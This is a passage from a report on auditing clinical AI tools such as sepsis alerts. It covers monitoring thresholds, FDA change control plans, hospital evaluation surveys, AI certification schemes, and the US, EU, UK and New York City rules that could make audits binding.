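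Only outcomes can settle that, and they arrive late. Discharge codes are not available until patients leave, and chart reviews take longer. Adverse event reports and staff complaints come sooner but miss many errors.

Liu and colleagues also describe "hard stop" thresholds, which are minimum performance levels agreed in advance. If the system falls below one, the hospital immediately stops using it. The length of the review period matters as much as the threshold. Suppose the hospital would stop using the alert if measured sensitivity fell below 50%. With monthly reviews of 50 sepsis cases, an alert whose true sensitivity was still 60% would measure below 50% by chance in about 6% of months, so the chance of a false stop within a year would be roughly even. With quarterly reviews of 150 cases, the yearly chance would be about 2%. If true sensitivity dropped to 45%, a quarterly review would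 detect the drop nearly 90% of the time. As with *KAISEN*'s alarms, a hospital should work out these limits on its own data.

### How a successful alert can look worse

Staff act on alerts, which changes the outcomes that auditors later use to judge the alerts. Suppose the hospital defines sepsis as infection with organ failure, and early antibiotics prevent organ failure in 60 of the 360 patients whom the alert correctly flagged. Auditors working from the records would count these 60 as false alarms.

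| | Without the effect of treatment | In the records |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases | 600 | 540 |
| Correct alerts | 360 | 300 |
| False alarms | 640 | 700 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 55.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 36% | 30% |

The lower end of the interval for sensitivity would be about 51%, so the alert would fail its overall pass mark because it had helped patients. If the developer retrained the model on these records, the model could learn that such patients are at low risk and stop flagging them. Flagged patients get extra tests, which bias the figures the other way.

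Running the alert silently avoids both effects, but hiding an alert that already helps patients would be hard to justify. A hospital that introduces the alert ward by ward can run it silently on the wards still waiting. The hospital can also compare deaths and time to antibiotics between wards with and without the alert to measure its benefit directly.

### Updates that the FDA approves in advance

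Developers of regulated devices can't always release a correction immediately, because the FDA normally evaluates a device at one point in time and a significant change can require a new submission. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that a 2022 law created an exception, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future updates in its application and, if the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, can make them without applying again.

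FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with acceptance criteria;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

For a sepsis alert, a plan might allow yearly retraining on newer data, as long as sensitivity stayed above a stated level in every age group. The plan could not extend an alert for adults to children, because IMDRF limits such plans to the original intended use. IMDRF also expects manufacturers to have a mechanism to stop the release of an update that fails to meet its criteria. If a manufacturer departs from an authorised plan, the device generally violates US law, and the FDA can seize it or go to court.

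The guidance, which the FDA reissued in August 2025, is not binding. The agency's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* also lists a final guidance on change control plans for medical devices in general. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is again among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal 2027.

Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans. Of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, only 43 (5.4%) had one (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026, *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*). 74% of the plans reported how the manufacturer would notify users of changes (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). The researchers could not identify what kept manufacturers from using the plans.

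A hospital still needs its own audit when a product has an authorised plan, because the FDA approves the method for updating the model before the updated model exists. Plans can allow different updates at different sites, so two hospitals with the same product may run different models. A hospital should ask whether the product has a plan, which changes it allows, and how much notice the vendor will give. Some decision-support software is not legally a device, so its vendor can update it without an FDA plan.

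### How many hospitals evaluate their own models

The best figures come from a 2024 survey of US hospitals, which ASTP/ONC, the federal health IT office, published in September 2025. In that survey, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their health record software. The table shows how many of those hospitals had evaluated models on data from their own hospital or health system.

| Type of evaluation | At least some models | All or most models | Don't know |
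|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after introduction | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Almost every hospital that did not report evaluation after introduction answered "don't know", and only about 3% said they did none.

Earlier reports showed fewer hospitals evaluating their models, partly because of how they counted them. A Health Affairs study of the 2023 survey found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had checked accuracy on their own data, according to MedTech Dive, and 44% had checked for bias, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025). ASTP/ONC reports nearly the same 2023 figures, 63% and 44%, for hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models. Including hospitals that evaluated only some or a few raises the figures to 80%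 and 73%.

Even the 58% for evaluation after introduction probably overstates how many hospitals do anything like a full audit. The survey did not define evaluation, so briefly checking a dashboard could count, and only about half of the hospitals responded. The rate was much lower among independent hospitals (38%) than among members of a hospital system (62%).

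## Certification schemes and technical standards, and what they check

A hospital that audits its own models may want an outside body to confirm that it does so properly, and a buyer may want similar assurance about a vendor. *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification* (Hughes, 2026) notes that private bodies have begun to offer certificates while federal regulation lags. A certificate can cover how an organisation governs its AI, how a developer manages its work, or how well a particular model performs. Only a certificate of performance would show whether a hospital's sepsis alert works, and most of the new schemes don't offer one.

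| Scheme or standard | What it covers | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission certification | A healthcare organisation's governance | First award in July 2026 |
| URAC accreditation, user track | Governance at a hospital, insurer or pharmacy | First awards in August 2026 |
| URAC accreditation, developer track | A developer's processes | First awards in August 2026 |
| American College of Radiology accreditation | A radiology facility's governance and monitoring | Ten pilot sites due in early 2027 |
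| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's system for managing AI | Published in 2023 |
| BS 30440 | A healthcare AI product | Published in 2023 |
| Assurance laboratories | The performance of a particular model | Proposed in 2023 |

### The Joint Commission's certification

The Joint Commission is a non-profit that sets standards for US hospitals and accredits them. In June 2025 it announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), the group behind the draft model card, and promised playbooks and a new certification (Joint Commission, 2025). The two organisations issued joint guidance that September. The certification followed in June 2026, after the Joint Commission convened more than 20 coalitions and expert groups, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*.

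The Joint Commission's AI certification programme is voluntary, and organisations it doesn't accredit can also apply. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* lists five areas: governance; data management; reducing risk and bias; monitoring and validation; and transparency, education and training. The Joint Commission does not certify products, nor does it judge whether a hospital uses a product for an appropriate purpose, according to *Joint Commission Launches AI Governance Certification for Health Care* (2026), a note by the law firm Hooper Lundy.

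The 2025 guidance, Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, gives more detail. It advises hospitals to:

- ask the vendor how it tested the tool and looked for bias, and whether it will validate the tool on a sample that represents the hospital;
- keep testing the tool after introduction, more often if it affects clinical decisions than if it does paperwork;
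- check for bias on local data, both before and after introduction;
- report AI-related safety events in confidence to an independent organisation;
- train staff, and tell patients when AI directly affects their care.

A hospital that did all this would have completed much of an audit. But the guidance doesn't specify a performance measure or pass mark, or mention calibration. It describes the "black box" problem without suggesting a way to test for shortcuts. Several of the duties on bias apply only "when possible" or "when appropriate".

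The guidance also advises hospitals to reserve the right to audit vendors' compliance with the data use agreement, but this right does not include access to the model for testing. More usefully, it suggests that the agreement cover rights to local performance data, which could help a hospital publish its results.

### How the reviewer examined the first hospital system

Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), the largest health network in New Jersey, announced in July that it was the first to earn the certification. Its chief digital officer, Joel Klein, described the assessment in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). The reviewer used "tracers", a method from ordinary hospital inspections. For each one, the reviewer picked an AI tool from the hospital's inventory and asked for everything connected with it, including the vendor contract,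 the data the hospital used to evaluate the tool, and how the hospital rated the tool's risk.

The reviewer then interviewed the people who use the tool. Klein says the questions included whether staff follow it slavishly or don't know it exists. One emergency nurse said the team treats the output as another data point, like a white blood cell count. A results table can't show how staff use a tool, and an alert with a sensitivity of 60% does little good if nurses have stopped reading it.

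One weakness of tracers as a test of the models themselves is that they cover only a sample. If a hospital had 50 tools and one had a serious fault, a reviewer who traced three at random would have a 6% chance of choosing the faulty one. The reviewer could not choose a tool that was missing from the inventory.

The other is that a reviewer can read an evaluation without checking its figures, and Klein's account doesn't mention any recalculation. If the invented hospital had never compared the sepsis alert's results by insurance, it could still show a contract, an overall sensitivity of 60% and a risk rating, and the reviewer wouldn't learn from these that the alert misses half the cases in group B. Hackensack Meridian's announcement also gives no performance figures for any tool.

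### URAC's accreditation for users and developers

URAC, which accredits organisations from small pharmacies to large insurers, launched its health AI programme in 2025, with separate tracks for users and developers. *Dr. Shawn Griffin Presentation* (Griffin, 2026), a set of slides by URAC's chief executive, lists clinical oversight, bias mitigation and staff training among the topics for users.

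Fierce Healthcare's *URAC starts AI accreditation for users and developers of health AI* describes what applicants submit. Developers provide information about their training data and explain how they test models before release, deal with drift, and tell customers about intended uses and limits. Users explain how they will test and monitor a tool in their own setting and make sure it suits their patients. An independent board then reviews an anonymised application, which should prevent the applicant's reputation from influencing the decision.

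URAC doesn't expect a small community clinic to have the same procedures as a large academic hospital. Griffin says reviewers will ask each applicant for its plan. Organisations with few staff can therefore be accredited, but two accredited hospitals may have tested the same alert to very different standards.

The first three accreditations came in August 2026. Pennic (2026), in *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*, names the recipients:

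- Guidehealth, which runs population health platforms, as developer and user;
- RediMinds, an AI consulting company, as developer and user;
- SandsRx, a specialty pharmacy business, as user.

None of them is a hospital, and RediMinds earned its accreditation for tools that support a dispute resolution centre. The process led RediMinds to write formal rules on staff use of unapproved AI, restrict what staff may enter into public language models, and disclose more about its own tools. These precautions are sensible, but they concern privacy and transparency more than whether a model's answers are correct.

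Griffin told Fierce Healthcare that the seal shows someone independent has audited an organisation "to make sure that this is trustworthy". Buyers should rely instead on the more careful wording on URAC's website, which states that accreditation confirms conformity with URAC's process and governance standards and "does not certify legal/regulatory compliance or AI system safety/effectiveness".

### Radiology comes closer to measuring performance

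The American College of Radiology (ACR) announced its accreditation programme on 1 December 2026. Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026) reports that the programme will assess how a facility governs its AI tools, keeps data secure and private, connects the tools to its other systems, tests them locally before accepting them, trains its staff and keeps track of how well the tools perform. The programme will cover FDA-regulated products and some AI software that is not regulated as a medical device.

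In 2026, the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine approved a practice parameter, a professional standard that requires local acceptance testing, in which a facility tries a product on its own cases before using it on patients. According to the ACR's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026), the standard also guides facilities to list every AI tool with its version and intended use, watch for drift, and define rules for when to stop using a tool.

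Accreditation will replace ARCH-AI, a scheme that began in June 2024. The American College of Radiology explains that facilities in ARCH-AI attest to their own compliance. Accreditation will instead rely on peer reviewers, and the college said it needed enough qualified reviewers before it could start, according to Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program*.

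The college also runs Assess-AI, a registry that measures how well imaging tools agree with radiologists. A language model extracts a label, such as "bleeding" or "no bleeding", from each de-identified radiology report, and the registry compares that label with the AI tool's output. Facilities can review cases where the two disagree and compare their results with those of other sites using AI for the same purpose. Assess-AI covers a dozen uses, including bleeding in the skull, collapsed lungs and bone age. It also collects anonymised patient demographics, so in principle it could report results by group.

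This is the closest any of these schemes comes to a shared results table, but the labels can be biased because radiologists may have seen the AI's answer before writing their reports. Suppose 50 patients have a bleed and the software finds 45. The radiologists confirm those 45 and catch three of the other five. The reports then contain 48 bleeds, and the software's sensitivity appears to be 94% (45 of 48) instead of 90%. The two bleeds that both the software and the radiologists missed would not show up as disagreements. A facility could estimate the error by having radiologists reread a random sample without the software, much as the invented hospital did with its sepsis charts.

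### BS 30440, ISO/IEC 42001 and the testing standards

BS 30440, which the British Standards Institution (BSI) published in 2023, is closer to an audit of a product. It sets out criteria that an outside assessor can check, from the first idea through development, validation and deployment to monitoring. The criteria include clinical benefit, performance, safe integration into clinical work, ethics and socially equitable outcomes. The standard covers regulated devices and products such as health chatbots. BSI sells the full text, and its public summary lists these topics but not the measures behind them. A hospital should therefore ask a certified vendor for the assessor's figures and for details of the patients and model version the vendor based them on.

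ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations in any industry. It requires them to set an AI policy, assess the risks and the possible effects on people, carry out internal audits, and keep improving their procedures. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, including what their auditors must know about AI. Certificates of this kind normally last three years, with a check each year.

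Health software companies have started to advertise their ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Net Health (2026) announced its certificate in June as proof of responsible AI management. A hospital can reasonably infer that a certified company has procedures for finding and handling risks, but it can't infer anything about the sensitivity of the company's products, because the standard sets no level of accuracy. A company could follow its procedures faithfully and still sell a model that ranks patients badly.

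Standards for testing medical AI itself have taken longer. In 2025 the International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes many of the technical standards for medical devices, was preparing IEC 63450, on testing devices that use machine learning, and IEC 63521, on evaluating their performance. They matter for a common protocol because a manufacturer could use the same tests for regulators in several countries.

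### The schemes against the core of an audit

The table compares published criteria with the main steps of an audit. "Encouraged" means that a document recommends a step but does not require it. The Joint Commission column describes the 2025 guidance, and the commission's certification standards may be stricter. The URAC column draws partly on HIT Consultant's description of URAC's standards on fairness and transparency.

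| Audit step | Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | URAC | American College of Radiology | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test on local patients | Encouraged | Required of users, who write their own plan | Required before use | Absent |
| Calibration | Absent | Absent from public criteria | Absent from public criteria | Absent |
| Patient subgroups | Encouraged; no groups or measures named | Required as a process; no measures named | Absent from public criteria | Required only as part of assessing effects on people |
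| Explanation tests | Absent | Required to document how models work; no test named | Absent from public criteria | Absent |
| Documentation | Encouraged, including a model card | Required | Required; inventory with versions and intended use | Required |
| Re-audit | Encouraged; no interval given | Required to monitor for drift | Required to monitor continuously; stop rules in the practice parameter | Required for the management system, not for each model |

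The schemes' requirements are most similar for documentation and monitoring, and differ most on what to measure. Calibration does not appear in any column of the table, so a hospital could hold several of these certificates even if its sepsis alert predicted 900 cases and only 600 occurred.

There is still a good argument for certifying governance. A certificate for a model covers only the version tested, and a product like Epic's second sepsis model can differ from one hospital to the next. A hospital with a working audit process can check each new version as it arrives. Olsen (2026) also reports in *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* that the Joint Commission designed its programme for everyone from major health systems to small rural clinics, and many small clinics could not do much statistical work.

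A certifier could ask for more evidence without setting one pass mark for everyone. It could require an audit report for each high-risk tool, with the two-by-two table for every named patient group and a calibration plot if the tool gives a risk. During a tracer, the reviewer could recalculate one figure from the underlying results table. This would take little time and would show whether the hospital had the data.

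### Assurance laboratories and the dispute over industry influence

In a December 2023 JAMA article, Nigam Shah, John Halamka and colleagues proposed a national network of assurance laboratories to test health AI models for developers and hospitals. The group included several leaders of CHAI and two federal officials, one from the FDA and one from ONC.

Supporters argue that many hospitals lack the staff and data to test models themselves. If five hospitals like the invented one pooled their sepsis cases for the same version of the alert, the smallest gap they could detect between insurance groups would fall from 14 points to about 6. A laboratory could also keep its test cases secret from vendors, which a public benchmark can't do.

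Critics object to who would run the laboratories. CHAI's members include large technology companies such as Microsoft and Google, and big academic hospitals that develop AI or invest in it. In 2024 Republican members of Congress questioned whether laboratories linked to these organisations could fairly judge products that compete with the organisations' own. Startups also worried that established companies would write rules that only they could afford to follow. In 2025 officials at the US health department said that CHAI did not speak for the government.

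CHAI responded to the first concern with draft rules requiring laboratories to disclose conflicts of interest with developers. Its defenders also argue that the people who build and use these systems know most about how they fail, and that an agreed private standard can change faster than a regulation. The 2025 guidance similarly argues that voluntary reporting of safety events would avoid a "stifling regulatory burden".

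Disclosing a conflict of interest is a weak remedy, because a buyer learns that a laboratory has a reason to favour a product but not whether it did. Publishing the counts for each patient group, including failed tests, would let others check. The critics' objection applies less to the methods than to the verdicts. There is reason to be suspicious of a pass mark written by a vendor's partner, but a formula for net benefit is the same whoever proposes it.

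Even an independent laboratory could not replace local testing, because the same model can perform very differently at different hospitals, as the second Epic model did.

### Whether certification makes patients safer

The AI programmes are too new to provide evidence on this. The Joint Commission and URAC made their first awards in the summer of 2026, and the radiology pilots have not begun.

Ordinary hospital accreditation offers a rough comparison. In The BMJ in 2018, Lam, Figueroa and colleagues compared accredited US hospitals with hospitals that state agencies had inspected instead. For 15 common medical conditions, 10.2% of patients at accredited hospitals died within 30 days, compared with 10.6% at the others, a difference that did not meet the study's threshold for statistical significance. Readmission rates were slightly lower at accredited hospitals, at 22.4% compared with 23.2%.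 Patients at hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better on these outcomes than patients at hospitals accredited by other private organizations.

The comparison suggests that a certificate for good processes may add little to patients' outcomes, though it doesn't show that outside checks are useless, because the comparison hospitals were inspected. The same could be true of AI, or certification could have a larger effect, since many hospitals have only recently begun to govern AI tools.

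To measure the effect of certification, a study could follow the same tools at the same hospitals before and after certification, alongside hospitals still waiting for their assessment. It could count missed cases, false alarms and the faults that staff found and corrected. Simply comparing certified hospitals with the rest wouldn't isolate that effect, because the first to apply are likely to be the best prepared. Klein says that AI governance at Hackensack Meridian dates from long before the programme existed.

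## Making audits binding

None of the main US, EU or UK laws on medical AI requires a hospital to measure accuracy, calibration and results by patient group for every system it uses. An audit standard becomes binding only when someone with power over vendors or hospitals requires it, which can happen in seven main ways.

| Route | Who must comply | What happens otherwise | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
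| Device approval | Manufacturer | It cannot legally sell the product | Some decision-support software is not a device |
| Software certification | Vendors of certified record software | They lose the certificate | The government can drop a requirement |
| Anti-discrimination law | Hospitals and insurers that receive federal money | Investigation, lawsuits, loss of funds | It covers only certain groups |
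| Payment conditions | Hospitals that treat publicly insured patients | Lower payments or none | Payers rarely ask for evidence about AI |
| Accreditation | Hospitals | They lose the accreditation | AI certificates are still voluntary |
| Purchase contract | Vendor | The hospital can withhold payment or leave | Small hospitals have little bargaining power |
| Liability | Whoever a court holds responsible | Damages | It works only after a patient has suffered harm |

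Certification and payment rules can be much stronger together than either is alone. Certification of health record software is voluntary in the United States, but Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65, pays hospitals less if they don't use certified software. As a result, more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use it, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). For two years, this combination let the government demand documentation about AI tools in nearly every US hospital.

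### The US documentation rule and its repeal

ONC, the federal health IT office, created the requirement in its HTI-1 rule. Vendors had to comply from 31 December 2024, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC's Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*. They had to give users the 31 source attributes for each predictive tool they supplied and manage the tool's risks. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that vendors had to publish information about their risk management online, with no conditions on access, and review it every year.

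The rule's definition of a predictive tool did not depend on the level of risk or the intended use (DLA Piper, *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program*, 2023), so it could cover both a sepsis alert and a model that predicts missed appointments. But the rule required disclosure, not an audit. Vendors supplied the information about their own tools, and the rule set no minimum score for passing.

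In December 2025 the US health department (HHS), which includes ONC, proposed a new rule, HTI-5, that would remove both requirements. It released the final version on 26 October 2026. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, and a few changes follow on 1 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a procedural review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that HTI-5 cuts 14 of the programme's 60 criteria and revises seven. The decision support criterion is among the seven, so it remains, but without the requirements for source attributes or risk management.

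The proposal, HHS's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), cited cost as well as the lack of evidence that anyone used the source attributes. Developers had called the requirements burdensome and harmful to innovation. They also objected that the rule bound vendors of certified software but not the many other technology companies selling similar tools. HHS conceded that it lacked the authority to treat them all alike. It also cited a January 2025 executive order directing agencies to review rules hindering American dominance in AI.

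Nonalgorithmic reports three reasons for the final rule: clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, compliance costs discouraged investment, and algorithm safety falls under the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The final rule, HHS's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), describes its broader aim as reducing developers' work and increasing competition, which should give hospitals more products to choose from.

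HHS expects the rule to save $1.55 billion, or about $108 million a year, as Pennic reports. That total covers every change in HTI-5, including many unrelated to AI, so it doesn't show what the source attributes cost. Part of the burden also came from a separate requirement that certified software support predictive tools using any item on a national list of health data, even a phone number. The proposal narrowed that list, which would have cut costs without removing any disclosure.

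The main objection is that the documents were meant for hospital committees, not bedside clinicians. Nonalgorithmic argues that a committee could use them as evidence before a tool went live and later as a record of what the vendor had promised. A committee that reads a document once before a purchase would barely affect figures on daily use, so the government's first reason is weak. The government's point about unequal treatment is stronger, but it supports extending the rule to other vendors as much as dropping it.

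HHS also treated a similar argument differently in the same rule. It had planned to remove all 13 privacy and security criteria but kept them after providers objected. Small and rural providers were the most worried because they have the least power to get such features written into a contract, according to Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*. Gayed, who writes for investors, defends the distinction, arguing that buyers can't easily verify security themselves, whereas how a vendor explains its AI is a design choice. But a small hospital can't easily verify who was in a model's training data either, and it has no more power to demand that information.

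The EHR Association (2026), which represents vendors of health record software, welcomed several of the changes while it was still studying the rule. *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals* (Yesil, 2026), a short article, reports that Epic has promised to keep providing its documentation voluntarily, but cites no source for this. A hospital that wants a binding commitment can require the 31 attributes in the purchase contract and again with every update, as Nonalgorithmic suggests.

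### What still binds US vendors and hospitals

The FDA regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images or signals;
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines;
- it supports or provides recommendations to a health professional;
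- it lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The hip fracture detector fails the first condition, so it is a device. The sepsis alert is harder to classify, because a nurse who sees "45%" can't easily work out how the model reached that number. The FDA's 2022 guidance listed software that warns of sepsis among its examples of devices, yet Epic's first sepsis model had spread to hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance. In January 2026 the agency loosened its guidance. For example, it no longer intends to enforce device rules on software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software is otherwise exempt.

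The rules for language models are less settled. In 2026, the FDA published a nonbinding discussion paper on generative AI devices. *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) describes one response, in which a telehealth trade group asked the agency to hold manufacturers accountable.

Nonalgorithmic says that the nondiscrimination rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act is now the only federal minimum for decision-support tools that the FDA does not regulate. The rule bars hospitals, insurers and others that receive federal health money from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability when they use tools that support decisions about patient care. Since May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use these characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from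 those tools.

This rule comes closest to a legal duty to compare patient groups, but it leaves large gaps. The duty to search depends on a model's inputs, not its results, so it would not have pointed to racial bias in the algorithm that predicted cost, which did not use race as an input. The general ban on discrimination would still have applied. The rule also leaves out differences by insurance and tools that work equally badly for everyone. In April 2025, an executive order also told agencies to give low priority to cases about unintended unequal effects, which make up most of the disparities an audit finds.

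The repeal also makes Section 1557 harder to apply. When the government judges whether a hospital's efforts were reasonable, it considers what the developer told the hospital about possible discrimination. The hospital must still make those efforts, but HTI-5 removes the developer's duty to supply much of that information.

State laws mostly deal with disclosure and human review. Since 2025, California has required clinics and hospitals to label messages that generative AI writes about a patient's health, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. It also bars health insurers from letting AI alone decide that care is not medically necessary. Since January 2026, Texas has required providers to tell patients when they use AI in treatment. A hospital could obey all three laws without calculating its alert's sensitivity. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that included impact assessments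 for high-risk AI, but postponed it before it took effect.

### The EU's two sets of rules

Under European Union medical device law, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment already needs approval from a notified body, a private organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. The EU's 2024 AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that a notified body must assess under device law.

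The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its data for bias, keep technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. A hospital that uses the system must follow those instructions, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties would produce much of the evidence an audit needs. The Act also allows developers to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect bias, under strict safeguards, which could help auditors compare groups. But it requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, without setting a pass mark, and it does not require each hospital to repeat the developer's tests on its own patients.

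The duties have not started because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

| High-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses on the Act's own list, such as triage of emergency patients | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need outside assessment, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

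The AI Act's requirements will therefore apply to most AI medical devices from August 2028. The Act overlaps with medical device law in areas such as risk management and documentation. Manufacturers can combine the paperwork, and one notified body can check both sets of requirements. Industry groups still consider this duplication, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed to take medical devices out of the part of the AI Act that applies directly. The Commission could then add AI requirements through device law. Supporters expect a simpler process, while critics fear that the AI requirements will arrive later or be weaker.

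The EU has also adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets courts order a company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A developer with a careful audit report would be in a better position than one without, which gives companies a reason to pay for audits that no regulator requires.

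### The UK regulator's plans

The UK has no general AI law. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates AI devices under rules that mostly date from 2002, although stricter duties to monitor devices and report incidents took effect in June 2025. Manufacturers can still place some medical software in the lowest risk class and declare for themselves that it complies. The MHRA intends to move much of it into higher classes, where an outside body must assess it.

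In September 2025 the agency set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to recommend a new framework, with publication planned for 2026. It also runs the AI Airlock, a programme where developers and regulators test ways to assess difficult products, such as language models. The two NHS safety standards already bind manufacturers and health organisations in England, so the quickest way to require audits there might be to revise a standard to specify audit evidence in the safety case, which would not require a new institution.

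### New York City's audit law

A legal duty to audit doesn't guarantee many audits. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the employer must post a summary online and notify candidates.

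In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers for the audit reports and notices required by New York City's Local Law 144, which regulates automated hiring tools. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit. Nobody could tell how many of the others had broken the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgement or largely determine the decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does so. An employer that had posted nothing might have had no such tool, or might have decided that a recruiter's involvement exempted it.

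For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of the system. They found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and that people disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The law also sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish audit results that show a large gap and keep using the tool.

Enforcement was weak too. The city relied on complaints, and it received only two in two years, according to the New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). Rejected candidates seldom know that software ranked them, so few would know to complain. The city examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

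A health law could avoid the worst of this by requiring every hospital to file a list of its AI tools, with a reason for each one it considers exempt. Inspectors could then spot missing audits and challenge the reasons for exemption. Patients are no more likely than job candidates to know which software affected them, so the regulator would also need to inspect hospitals without waiting for complaints. Official checks can put useful facts on record. Nonalgorithmic reports that Medicare sent compliance demands to four of the six AI vendors in WISeR, its pilot of AI-assisted treatment approvals, according to documents that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit and released in October 2026.

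### Pass marks and trade secrets

Regulators find it hard to punish a failure that nobody has defined, and no single minimum sensitivity or net benefit suits every hospital. But they can punish a hospital for skipping a required step. A law could require the hospital to register its pass mark and main patient groups before testing, and to report the result afterwards, whatever it was. An inspector could check in minutes when the hospital did each, without judging whether 55% was the right pass mark for the sepsis alert.

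Clinical trials already work this way, and their record shows that registration needs enforcement. US law requires many trials to post results within a year of completion. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials whose results were due. Only 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all, and the study found no sign that the government had fined anyone. The 64% is still far higher than New York's 5%, perhaps because a public register shows which results are missing.

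Trade secrecy is easier to deal with, because an auditor or regulator can see information that the public can't. The EU's AI Act gives authorities access to documentation and training data, and in limited cases to source code, and obliges them to keep it confidential. A US law could similarly give the regulator the full evidence and make the two-by-two table for each patient group public. The certification programme already generally prohibits vendors of certified software from stopping hospitals from discussing its usability, its security or their experience of using it. ONC could state explicitly that this protection covers local audit results.

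### Auditors paid by the audited

An auditor who depends on a vendor for the next contract has a reason to be lenient. New York's law bars anyone who helped develop or use the tool from auditing it, as well as anyone with a financial interest in the employer or vendor. But the employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor. European manufacturers likewise choose and pay the notified body that assesses their device.

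The best evidence on this comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with 473 plants, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Under the usual system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers changed four things:

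- they assigned the auditors at random;
- they paid them a fixed fee from a central fund;
- other engineers repeated some of the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more for accurate reports.

Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, and it is easier to remeasure smoke than to recheck the accuracy of a sepsis alert. Still, every part of the design has a counterpart in health care. Vendors could pay into a common fund that assigns auditors, and a second auditor could recalculate some of the figures from the case-level results table. The second auditor can do this accurately only if the hospital has kept that table, so the law should require hospitals to keep it.

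### Frequent updates and small hospitals

If a vendor updates its sepsis alert every three months and the law requires an audit once a year, three of every four versions will reach patients without one. A shorter test could cover the updates between audits. The audit's approval would apply to one version and lapse when the version changed, unless the hospital ran the new version on its stored cases and the results stayed within agreed limits. The invented hospital's 10,000 admissions already have outcome labels, so the test would take little more than computing time. The hospital would have to keep adding recent cases, or the test would gradually go out of date. Where the FDA has authorised a change control plan, the same limits could go into the purchase contract.

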